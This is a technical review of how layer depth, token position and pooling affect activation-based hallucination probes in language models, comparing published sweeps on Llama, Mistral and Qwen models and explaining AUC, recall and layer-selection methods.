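# Layer, token position and pooling choices in activation-based hallucination probes

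## What a hallucination probe reads from a language model

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses some of the numbers a large language model computes while writing to estimate how likely the text is to be false. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean fluent output that is factually wrong, but they disagree on exactly what the term covers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for it, and use the broadest definition, which includes any error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, limit the term to fabricated names, dates, citations and similar details.

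Checking a model's text with a probe takes less work than looking up every claim or having the model answer many times and seeing whether the answers agree. The probe reuses activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it produces the text. A single paragraph yields millions of these numbers, so the probe's builder has to choose which ones to use.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

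A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of Ada Lovelace, and it writes "Ada Lovelace was born in 1823." The name is right, but the year is invented; she was born in 1815. Say the sentence splits into nine tokens: "Ada", "Love", "lace", "was", "born", "in", "18", "23" and the full stop. Real models split words and numbers in different ways, but the exact split doesn't affect this example. The model has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

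Each token enters as a vector of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The layers then work on these vectors one after another. At each token a layer makes two additions: its attention block adds information gathered from other tokens, and its feedforward block, a small network that works on one token at a time, adds a second vector. With h(t, ℓ) for the vector of token t after layer ℓ:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention(t, ℓ) + feedforward(t, ℓ)

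Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole architecture as a running sum for each token. The sum is usually called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state, or activation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. Whatever layer 14 added is still part of the sum at layer 15, and at layer 32, unless a later addition cancels it. A probe on layer 15 therefore has a fair chance of finding what a probe on layer 14 found. After the last layer, a matrix converts the newest token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

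Attention is causal, meaning that at token t it reads only the vectors of tokens 1 to t. The hidden states at "Ada" therefore don't depend on the year. The model produces "23" from the hidden states at "18", so those states exist before the error does. It computes the hidden states at "23" one step later, after taking that token as input, and these are the first in the sentence computed with the wrong year already written.

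### The grid of hidden states

The hidden states for the sentence, which has six words and a full stop, form a grid of 32 layers by nine tokens. These 288 hidden states contain about 1.2 million numbers in total. A 200-token biography has 6,400 hidden states, which contain about 26 million numbers.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, represent the same object as a tensor (a many-dimensional table) of layers × tokens × features and describe three problems with using it. It is so large that a classifier given all of it overfits unless there are many labelled examples. Its token dimension changes with the length of the response, but an ordinary classifier needs a fixed-size input. Its dimensions also differ between models, so a detector built for one model can't be used on another without changes.

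### The linear probe

The simplest probe uses one cell. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The vector w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, count d + 1 trainable numbers for a hidden state of size d, which is 4,097 in the running example.

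To train the probe, the builder runs the language model over many pieces of text, saves the hidden state at the chosen cell each time, and pairs it with a label y, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. (Some papers, including that of Orgad and colleagues, reverse these labels.) A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. A hallucinated item has a loss of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The language model stays frozen. Mrykhin and Malykh fit their baseline probe with the stock logistic regression from scikit-learn, a Python library.

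Many probes are more complex than this. Some replace the linear formula with a small neural network. Obeso and colleagues also test a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers below the probe. That version is more accurate, but the adapters change the model's own computation and possibly its text, so the probe no longer reads the unmodified model.

### What the label attaches to

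A label can apply to a whole response, a single token or an entity span, which is the run of tokens that makes up one name, date, number or citation.

Labels for whole responses take the least work to produce. Orgad and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. Sharma and colleagues do the same with automatic similarity scores and fixed cut-offs.

Entity labels take more work to produce. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, pick out the entities in each text and mark them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information"; they count the last two as hallucinated. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 sampled spans. On passages with planted errors, the pipeline found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. When a probe is trained and tested on such labels,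 the labeling errors affect both its training and its test scores.

At the finest level, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as giving every token position a score between 0 and 1. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) label each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, inside one, or outside. But most "token-level" labels are span labels that researchers have copied to each token in the span. *CORTEX* (2026) notes that when human annotators mark a token, its neighbours in the same span usually get the same mark. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The Lovelace sentence has the same problem, since "18" is correct.

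| | Ada | Love | lace | was | born | in | 18 | 23 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict token labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entity labels copied to tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe scores at layer 14 (made up) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The response label has no row because it is a single 1 for the whole sentence. It is also the first of the labels to restrict pooling, which is how a builder combines many tokens into one result. With a label on every token, each column is a separate training example and the builder need not pool at all. With an entity label, the builder can copy the label to each token in the span or pool within the span, for instance by taking the highest token score. With only a response label, copying it to every token would train the probe to treat "Ada Lovelace" as a fabrication,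 so the builder must either use one token to represent the response or pool all nine before making any comparison with the label.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) shows the same dependence within one project. It uses a probe that scores each token for token-level predictions and learned weighted pooling for span-level ones. Token-level labels can always be converted to response-level labels, since a response is wrong if any token in it is wrong, but the position of the error can't be recovered from a response-level label alone. Gupta and Buscaldi exclude response-level detectors from their comparison, arguing that a single score cannot be mapped onto tokens. That seems slightly too strong, because a detector that scores every token and keeps the maximum does produce token scores, although they are not checked individually during training.

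### AUC, and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Papers mostly report a probe's quality as AUC (also written AUROC). Suppose a probe scores five hallucinated entities and ten correct ones as follows:

- hallucinated: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.38
- correct: 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05

There are 50 ways to pair a hallucinated entity with a correct one. The hallucinated entity has the higher score in 10 + 9 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 43 of them, so the AUC is 43/50, or 0.86. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but less informative about using one.

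Unlike AUC, recall at a 10% false positive rate depends on a specific threshold. In the invented example, one of the ten correct entities may be flagged, so the threshold can drop to just above 0.50, where the only false alarm is the correct entity that scored 0.85. Three of the five hallucinated entities score above this threshold, so recall is 60%. Real results can be similar. On long texts from Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.8535 and a recall of 0.5878 at the same false positive rate. At these rates, in a document with 1,000 entities, 100 of them hallucinated, the probe would catch about 59 of the 100 and raise 90 false alarms, which most people would not guess from the AUC alone.

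The gap between AUC and precision widens as errors get rarer. In one of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, the first tokens of hallucinated spans make up 2.4% of the text. Their simplest classifier detects these tokens with an AUC of 0.900, but only 32% of the tokens it flags actually begin a hallucinated span.

AUC also depends on which items form the pairs. Sharma and colleagues point out that pooled AUC compares answers to different questions, so a detector can score well by recognising hard questions without telling a right answer from a wrong one. Their remedy is to compute AUC only among answers to the same question. A probe on the last prompt token, a popular position, reads a state computed before the answer began, so ten sampled answers to the same question all get the same score. Its within-question AUC is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever its pooled AUC.

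### Three choices on one sentence

To probe the Lovelace sentence, the builder first has to choose a row, which is a layer of the model. Papers often give the layer as a relative depth so that models of different sizes can be compared. For example, layer 14 of 32 is at 44%. The choice varies widely. Obeso and colleagues attach their probe at 95% of the depth, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. Mrykhin and Malykh default to 60% for their own method when they do not tune the depth, and Sharma and colleagues use nine layers, 15 to 23. Probe weights fitted at one layer generally do not work at another, so each candidate layer needs its own training run.

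The column matters at least as much in this example. In the table's made-up scores, a probe that reads only the full stop returns 0.30, and one that reads "23" returns 0.90. A builder couldn't choose "23" in advance without already knowing where the error was, so a practical system needs some rule for finding such tokens.

The builder can also read all nine columns and pool the scores. The mean of the nine scores is 0.24 and the maximum is 0.90. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the same probe misses the false year with mean pooling but catches it with maximum pooling.

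### Where the practice came from

Much of this work follows an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell put together 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical elements and companies, and fed them to OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. Their classifier was a small network with three hidden layers and about a million weights. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the topic. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, compared with about 50% for guessing.

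"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" tested probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last layer of two models. It focused on the middle and upper layers on the reasoning that the last layer mainly represents the next token and the early layers represent low-level features of the input. The best layer differed between the two models. The probes read only the final word of each statement, so no pooling was needed. That is reasonable for a short statement like "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" but much less so for a page of biography. The paper notes that in longer responses the activations may mix correct and incorrect information.

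The classifier also worked on a narrower range of statements than its accuracy suggested. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. For future work, Azaria and Mitchell had suggested combining several layers and using the activations of every word in the statement. Three years later, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still treats the choice of layer and the choice of token position as separate, open research questions.

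## How detection accuracy changes with layer depth

Since Azaria and Mitchell's early test of five layers, researchers have often reported that probes detect hallucinations more accurately from layers near the middle of a model than from the last one. Wang and colleagues open their paper by citing this as an established finding. The evidence for it is strong for short factual answers from Llama and Mistral models. In other settings the best layer can be much closer to the end, but the studies that report this differ from the others in so many ways that it is hard to identify the cause.

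### Short answers from Llama and Mistral models

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of layers. In all ten combinations of their two main models and five question sets, an intermediate layer gave the highest AUC, although which layer it was varied a good deal. The models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, have 32 layers each. The team trained a separate probe, a small neural network, for each layer of a frozen model. They trained it on 9,000 answers, kept the version with the lowest loss on another 1,000, and measured its AUC on a test set of 7,405 to 10,000. Every probe read the last generated token, and no answer was longer than 30 tokens. Three of the question sets (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiloQA) supply a passage with each question, while HotpotQA and TriviaQA supply only the question.

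How far the last layer falls behind the best one matters more than the finding that the best layer is always intermediate. That finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 32-layer model has only one last layer. If all 32 layers were equally good and random noise picked the winner each time, the chance that the last layer would never win in ten independent tries would be (31/32)^10, or about 73%.

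Wang and colleagues plot the last-layer scores but don't tabulate them. Two of their automatic rules for choosing a layer give a rough idea of the gap between the last layer and the best one. Both rules use intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. One rule picks the layer where this estimate is highest, which is often very late on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiloQA. The other picks the first substantial peak, which is usually close to the best layer.

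| Model and rule | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first peak | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highest value | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, first peak | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.903 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, highest value | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.853 |

The differences range from 4.4 to 9.9 AUC points, where one point is 0.01. They only approximate the gap between the best layer and the last, because the "highest value" layer is not always the last and the "first peak" layer is not always the best. On TriviaQA with the Llama model, for instance, choosing the layer by validation loss gives an AUC of 0.786, which would make the difference 7.9 points instead of 4.4. A gap of several points appears in both models and is large enough to matter to someone building a detector.

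The exact choice of layer matters less near the best layer. Wang and colleagues also fitted logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the layer their rule selected and at the three layers on either side. On TriviaQA, all seven layers scored between 0.847 and 0.856. On CoQA, the score fell from 0.811 at the selected layer to 0.751 three layers earlier. They write that performance "consistently degrades" away from the selected layer, but their results only partly support this. On SQuAD, the selected layer scored 0.858 and the layer three steps deeper scored 0.857. On PsiloQA, the score dropped from 0.885 at the selected layer to 0.792 one layer deeper, then rose to 0.873 two layers after that. This drop seems more likely to come from noise in fitting the probes than from the model losing the information in one layer and recovering it over the next two, because each layer only adds to the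 residual stream.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, locate the best layers more precisely. They trained seven kinds of detector on three models and four question sets, trying every second layer and keeping the one with the best validation AUC. The models answered each question in one sentence, without a supporting passage. The same layers were tried for every detector, so none benefited from a wider search. The table gives the lowest and highest layers selected across the seven detectors.

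| Model | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Median of all picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 12–16 | 12–14 | 12–14 | 14 | 14 (44%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B (40 layers) | 16 | 16–18 | 18–20 | 18 | 18 (45%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | 32–76 | 34–38 | 32–36 | 30–76 | 36 (45%) |

The layer picks agree closely on the two smaller models. For Llama-3.1-8B, 23 of the 28 picks are layer 14, and all 28 are within five layers of each other. The detectors share their training and test answers, so the picks are not independent, but random noise would not cluster them this tightly. The search covered the whole depth, including the last layer. Fujikawa and Sato list 17 searched layers for the 32-layer model, spaced two apart, so their numbering runs from 0 (the token embedding) to 32.

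They describe most of the accuracy curves on short answers as an inverted U that peaks at roughly 40–45% of the depth. The curves are flat near the peak. For the detectors that pool over tokens, moving two layers away from the selected layer lowers AUC by a median of 0.5 points, and by less than 1.3 points in nine cases out of ten. Using layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B instead of layer 14 therefore lowers AUC very little. Like Wang and colleagues, they show scores for the last layers only as curves.

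The selected layers are more spread out in the 70-billion-parameter model. Of the 28 selections, 21 lie between layers 30 and 38, five lie between 42 and 54, and two are at layer 76, which is 95% of the way through the model. Fujikawa and Sato explain that the outliers come from cases where the validation curve is flattest near its peak, so tiny differences determine which layer is selected. That is probably right, but it also means that a late layer did about as well as a middle one in those cases. The middle layers of this model are a safe choice on short questions, but they are not always clearly better.

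### Later optima in Qwen3 and in token-level probes

Mrykhin and Malykh found that detection accuracy peaked at later layers. They tested probes across the layers of three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), once at the last prompt token and once at the second-last token of the finished answer. The table gives the median best layer for each model across the three question sets, and for each question set across the three models.

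| | Last prompt token | Second-last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 19 (68%) | 19 (68%) |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 25 (69%) | 25 (69%) |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 53 (83%) | 57 (89%) |
| TriviaQA | 58% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 69% | 69% |
| MedQA | 83% | 89% |

None of these medians is near 45%. The last layer isn't the best either, and Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the best layer is typically between the middle and the end. However, each median comes from only three values, and several include one that means very little. On MedQA, the probes for Qwen3-0.6B score about 0.51–0.52, barely better than guessing, so which layer scores best is close to random.

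The two studies also disagree about where the peak lies as models grow. Fujikawa and Sato conclude that it stays at the same relative depth. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that its distance from the last layer is steadier, since their medians lie 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three sizes. Neither rule fits the other study's data. In the models of Fujikawa and Sato, the distance from the end grows from 18 layers to 22 and then to 44, while in Qwen3 the relative depth rises from 68% to 89%. For a new 64-layer model, the first rule puts the peak at about layer 29 and the second at about layer 54. Each rule is based on three models, so neither seems safe to apply to a new model family.

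There is less evidence favoring late layers for probes that score every token in long text. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, attach a small neural network at 95% of the depth by default and also search for a better position. They report layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is 69% of the depth, and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has only 28 layers. Layer 29 would be the last layer if the token embedding counts as layer 1, but it wouldn't exist if the embedding counts as layer 0. Liang and Wang don't explain their numbering, so the Qwen result can't safely be counted for or against late layers.

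The search behind these numbers is also small. It tried three random layers and then five that an optimiser proposed, so at most eight of the 32 layers in the Llama model. The quantity it maximised was not accuracy alone either. Liang and Wang define the utility of layer l as

U(l) = w · A(l) − (1 − w) · L(l)

where A is the probe's detection performance, L is the language model's own prediction loss, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets the balance between them. They also assume that L rises with the separability of hallucinated and correct text at the layer. A layer that separates the two well therefore earns a higher score through A and a penalty through L, so the winner need not be the most accurate layer. There is a further reason for caution, since their main results table prints identical figures for AUC and accuracy in every row for a trained probe, and these are different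 measures. Layer 22 is best treated as a sign that good layers exist past the middle for this kind of probe, and not as a measured optimum.

Obeso and colleagues also read activations from a late layer, by default at 95% of the depth (layer 30 of 32). Their good results show that a late layer can work well for names, dates and citations, but results from the default layer alone can't show whether it works better than layer 14.

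### Possible causes of the disagreement

Model family may explain the difference in peak depth. TriviaQA allows a rough check because both studies with full layer sweeps used it. Fujikawa and Sato's detectors mostly peak at 40–45% of the depth on Llama and Mistral models, while Mrykhin and Malykh's have median peaks of 58% and 68% on Qwen3. This is consistent with a difference between families, but the studies also graded answers and prompted models differently. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini judge the answers and asked for a complete sentence, while Mrykhin and Malykh checked whether the reference answer appeared in the output and asked the model to "Answer briefly."

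Model family can't fully explain the differences in recommended depth, because the depth varies even for one model. For Llama-3.1-8B, in its base or instruction-tuned version, the recommended depth is 44% in Fujikawa and Sato's short-answer experiments, 69% according to Liang and Wang, and 94% in Obeso and colleagues' setup.

The best depth probably depends on the task too. The Qwen3 experiments use the same model family and procedure throughout, yet the median best depth at the last prompt token is 58% on TriviaQA and 83% on MedQA. This is better evidence than any comparison between papers, although it comes from three models per question set, and one of them is at chance on MedQA. Token position had less effect there. Moving from the last prompt token to the second-last answer token changed the median best layer by 0, 0 and 4 layers in the three models.

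The selected layer shifts more with token choice in Fujikawa and Sato's experiments on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. They selected the layers again using responses of up to 256 tokens. The first three detectors in this table each read one fixed token position, and the others combine information from many tokens.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-Nemo-12B (40 layers) | Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) |
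|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Last-token probe | 30 | 12 | 48 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 28 | 12 | 48 |
| HaMI (averages the highest token scores) | 14 | 12 | 28 |
| HaMI with weighting by answer consistency | 14 | 12 | 28 |
| Mean pooling | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Feature-wise max pooling | 14 | 8 | 76 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, on the same responses and labels, the selected layers are 28 and 30 for the fixed-position detectors and 14 to 18 for the others. One possible reason is that a detector reading a single token near the end depends on attention to carry evidence there from the rest of the text, and later layers come after more rounds of attention. A detector that reads every token can use the evidence where it first appears.

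This split doesn't appear in the other two models. On Mistral-Nemo, the selected layers are all in the first half, and on the 70B model, feature-wise max pooling has the latest selected layer of any detector. The fixed-position detectors are also weak on this task, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.66, so their best layers are poorly determined. For example, the selected layer for the semantic entropy probe on the 70B model is layer 0, where its AUC is 0.528. In the numbering above, layer 0 is the token embedding, before the model has computed anything about the text. Small samples also make the best layers harder to determine. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 92 of the 956 training responses are correct.

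The attention argument also doesn't fit the results for token-level probes. These probes read the tokens of a name or date directly, which should let them do well at earlier layers, but Liang and Wang report a depth of 69% and Obeso and colleagues use 95%. Labelling each token instead of each response may change which layer is best. The published comparisons don't settle this, because studies with different kinds of labels also use different text, probes and selection rules.

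"Best layer" means something different when a probe has trainable components below it. In the LoRA version that Obeso and colleagues test, the adapted layers can learn during training to pass information about hallucination to the layer the probe reads. A probe at layer 30 has about twice as many adapted layers beneath it as one at layer 14, and might be more accurate for that reason alone.

The same worry applies to the Qwen3 results. Mrykhin and Malykh's main method adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which affects the hidden states at every layer. They don't state whether their layer sweep used this method or the plain linear probe. If it used the trainable vectors, the late peaks may partly reflect the extra training. A sweep with plain probes on the same three models would quickly show whether they do.

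Finally, some of the disagreement must be noise from picking the highest point of a flat curve. Fujikawa and Sato's test data for BioASQ and the 70B model contain 784 hallucinated answers and 1,845 correct ones. By a standard approximation, an AUC near 0.88 on a set of that size has a standard error a little under one point. The error in the difference between neighbouring layers is smaller, because they are scored on the same answers, but the difference itself is typically only half a point. A new sample of questions can therefore easily change which layer scores highest. This can move the pick by several layers, or by 40 if the curve is flat over that many layers. Noise seems less likely to explain why all three Qwen3 models have medians well past the middle.

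The Qwen3 sweeps therefore provide some direct support for task as a cause, and the flat curves and near-chance probes provide some for noise. Model family is a plausible cause, but it is confounded with differences in procedure. The case for the level of the label and for trainable parts below the probe rests mostly on arguments about what could happen.

### Why accuracy might peak in the middle

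The usual explanation for weaker detection in the last layers is that these layers turn to predicting the next token. Azaria and Mitchell started from this idea, and Wang and colleagues put it forward as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues noticed that intrinsic dimension often peaks twice across the layers, once in the middle and again, usually higher, near the output. They take the first peak as a sign of abstract meaning, which helps to detect hallucinations, and the second as the return of word-level detail that the model needs to choose its next word. Liang and Wang offer a similar explanation but don't test it.

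To support the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for three other tasks that depend on meaning: spotting sentences in which a random word has replaced a noun or verb, sorting news articles by topic, and sorting descriptions of things into categories such as athlete, building or film. They compared the layer their rule had selected with the three layers on either side. Between the selected layer and the one three layers deeper, the score fell from 0.825 to 0.817 on the first task, from 0.984 to 0.983 on news topics, and from 0.839 to 0.775 on categories. Only the category task showed a clear decline, and its best layer was the one just before the selected layer. This fits the idea that meaning is easiest to read around the middle layers, but the comparison stops three layers past the selected one and doesn't measure next-token information.

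They also trained probes on a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose with every layer and was highest at the last one, so a late decline does not occur in every deep network. This is consistent with next-token prediction causing the decline, since an image classifier has no next token to predict. But the comparison changes the architecture, data and task together, and training a network to classify images also favors putting class information in its last layer. The result therefore provides little evidence about language models.

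Wang and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would measure how well each layer's hidden state predicts the next token, remove the directions that carry this prediction from the last layer's states, and retrain the hallucination probe. If accuracy recovered, that would strongly support the next-token explanation.

A second explanation is that information about the model's confidence gets lost near the output. Under the first explanation, next-token material can make the signal harder to find without removing any of it, because later layers only add to the residual stream. Suppose that at layer 14 the probe's scores for hallucinated and correct answers form two bell curves whose centres lie 1.66 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.88. If later layers add unrelated variation that doubles the standard deviation, the centres are only 0.83 standard deviations apart and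 the AUC drops to 0.72, although the signal is as strong as before.

A probe could in principle avoid the extra variation by using a different direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, but it would need enough labelled examples to find one. Training probes on more data is an easy way to test whether this variation explains the last layer's lower accuracy. If it does, a last-layer probe should improve more than a middle-layer probe. If the information is missing from the last layer, more data won't close the gap.

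The model's output clearly still carries some information about whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues tested predictive entropy, an uncertainty score calculated from the model's output probabilities over several sampled answers. With answers cut to their first sentence, it averaged an AUC of 0.764 on the Llama model and 0.756 on the Mistral model, while middle-layer probes reached 0.875 and 0.869 on the same data. This gap doesn't show that information was lost before the output, since the probes learned from 9,000 labelled answers and the entropy score learned from none.

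The late optima are a problem for both explanations. If every language model lost its confidence information near the output, or if next-token information obscured it there, a layer close to the end should not be the best on any task where the probe works. But when the probe reads Qwen3 near the end of a MedQA answer, the best layer is a median of only three layers from the output. These answers are a single letter in a fixed format, so the model may have little next-token computation left to do at that point, leaving less to obscure the confidence information. That would make the result consistent with the next-token explanation, but it is a guess, which could be tested by asking the same medical questions in free-text form and repeating the sweep.

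Direct evidence shows that late layers are sometimes harder to read, but the evidence about why is only indirect. Of the two explanations, crowding by information about the next token fits the residual stream's running-sum structure better, because it doesn't require the model to cancel anything earlier layers added.

### Attention and feed-forward outputs

All the experiments above read the residual stream itself. A probe can also read just one of the two additions that a layer makes to it. For a linear probe with weights w, the total at layer ℓ splits into three parts:

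w·h(t, ℓ) = w·h(t, ℓ−1) + w·attention(t, ℓ) + w·feedforward(t, ℓ)

A probe on the residual stream applies the same weights to the sum of the earlier layers' output, the current layer's attention output and its feed-forward output. A probe on only the attention or feed-forward output doesn't read what earlier layers have added. This could help in late layers if the accumulated information lowers accuracy there, but the probe also loses anything useful that the earlier layers found. Accuracy could therefore vary more from layer to layer for these separate outputs than for the residual stream, because their contents don't carry over from one layer to the next.

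CH-Wang and colleagues probed attention and feed-forward states in 2023, before most of the work in this section. According to Obeso and colleagues, these were span-level probes trained to catch hallucinations during generation, on tasks such as summarising a document, where the error is a mismatch with the supplied text rather than a false fact such as an invented birth year. To flag a mismatch, a probe needs information about what the model took from the document, which the layer retrieves through attention. When a question is answered from memory, there may be nothing in the prompt to retrieve. So even if attention or feed-forward states work better for summarisation, the same may not hold for the factual errors that the later studies measure.

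## Methods for choosing the layer

The best layer varies with the model and probably with the task, so probe builders can't safely copy a layer number from another paper. Published methods range from fixing a relative depth in advance to training a probe on every layer. With a simple probe and a frozen model, training on every layer takes about half a minute, so a more complex method is worth using mainly if it finds better layers.

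### A fixed fraction of the depth

Picking a relative depth in advance takes the least compute. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much accuracy probes lose by using the most obvious default, the middle layer. They fitted logistic regression probes to the last token of texts from three datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The datasets supply both correct and hallucinated responses, which the models read instead of writing their own. On average, the last layer gave an AUC of 0.918, the middle layer 0.941 and the best layer in hindsight 0.952. Moving from the last layer to the middle gives about two thirds of the available gain without any search.

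Using the middle layer by default avoids a search for the best layer, but a probe needs labelled data at any layer. Lee and colleagues recommend this default to practitioners who have no labelled data, which can't be quite right. The middle layer also suits some models less well than others. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and its best layer on all three datasets was 18, four past the middle.

### Layer sweeps on held-out data

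In a layer sweep, the builder runs the language model once over the labelled texts and saves the hidden states from every candidate layer. The builder then fits one probe per layer on part of the data, scores each probe on a second part (the validation set), keeps the best-scoring layer, and tests its probe once on a third part. Cross-validation removes the need for a separate validation set. It splits the training data into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. Lee and colleagues report that a five-fold sweep of all layers takes about 30 seconds on one GPU for 5,000 examples.

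A strided sweep tries only some layers. Skipping every second layer is fairly safe because accuracy usually changes slowly between neighbours, but leaving out a whole region is riskier. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tried seven layers in the upper half of each of four models, using five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 training examples. Their probes read the activations of a separate model that checks another model's answer against retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was the earliest they tried, 16 layers from the output. When the best layer is at the edge of the grid, accuracy may still be rising beyond it, and Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier layer might be better. The remedy is to extend the grid until there are tested layers on both sides of the best one.

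Some sweeps rank the layers with a simpler probe than the final one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies behaviours other than hallucination, uses a mass-mean probe on all 32 layers of a model. This probe averages the hidden states of each class and scores a new text along the line between the two averages, so it needs no iterative fitting. However, the simpler probe and the final one may do best at different layers. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a score along the line between the class averages reached a mean AUC of only 0.834, against 0.952 for logistic regression at the same layers. They also ranked layers by Cohen's d, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. The top five layers by this measure were scattered through the model, and averaging their probes gave 0.943, compared with 0.954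 for the top five by cross-validated AUC. When a sweep with the final probe takes half a minute, using a simpler probe to rank the layers doesn't seem worth the risk.

### Bayesian optimisation over layer position

Bayesian optimisation tries to find a good layer without training a probe on each one. Liang and Wang begin with three random layers, train a probe at each, and measure its recall at a 10% false positive rate on validation data. They convert each result into the utility U(l) described earlier, with its penalty for the language model's own loss. They then fit a Gaussian process to these values. This is a statistical model that predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for the utility of every untried layer, with a smaller s near layers already tried. The next layer to try is the one with the highest expected improvement over U*, the best utility so far:

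EI = (m − U*)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), where z = (m − U*) / s

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Suppose U* is 0.60. A layer with m = 0.62 and s = 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.020, and a layer with m = 0.58 and s = 0.10 has an expected improvement of 0.031. The search therefore tries the second layer next, because its greater uncertainty leaves more chance of a large gain. Liang and Wang repeat this step five times and keep the best layer they have seen.

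The method saves time only when each trial is slow. If the builder trains LoRA adapters along with the probe, every candidate layer needs its own run through the language model, so running eight trials instead of 32 saves substantial time. With a frozen model, one pass provides the hidden states for all layers, and each further fit takes about a second. Liang and Wang describe the model as frozen during the search, although their training loss also includes a term for adapters. If the model is frozen, the penalty in U(l) has no purpose, since the model's own loss is the same whichever layer the probe uses.

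Liang and Wang also prove that the search gets arbitrarily close to the best layer as the number of trials grows. However, the proof covers a different rule for picking the next layer. It also offers little reassurance about eight trials, because it applies as the number of trials grows, and 32 trials are enough to test all 32 layers. They don't compare their chosen layers with the result of a full sweep, which would have been the natural test.

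### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

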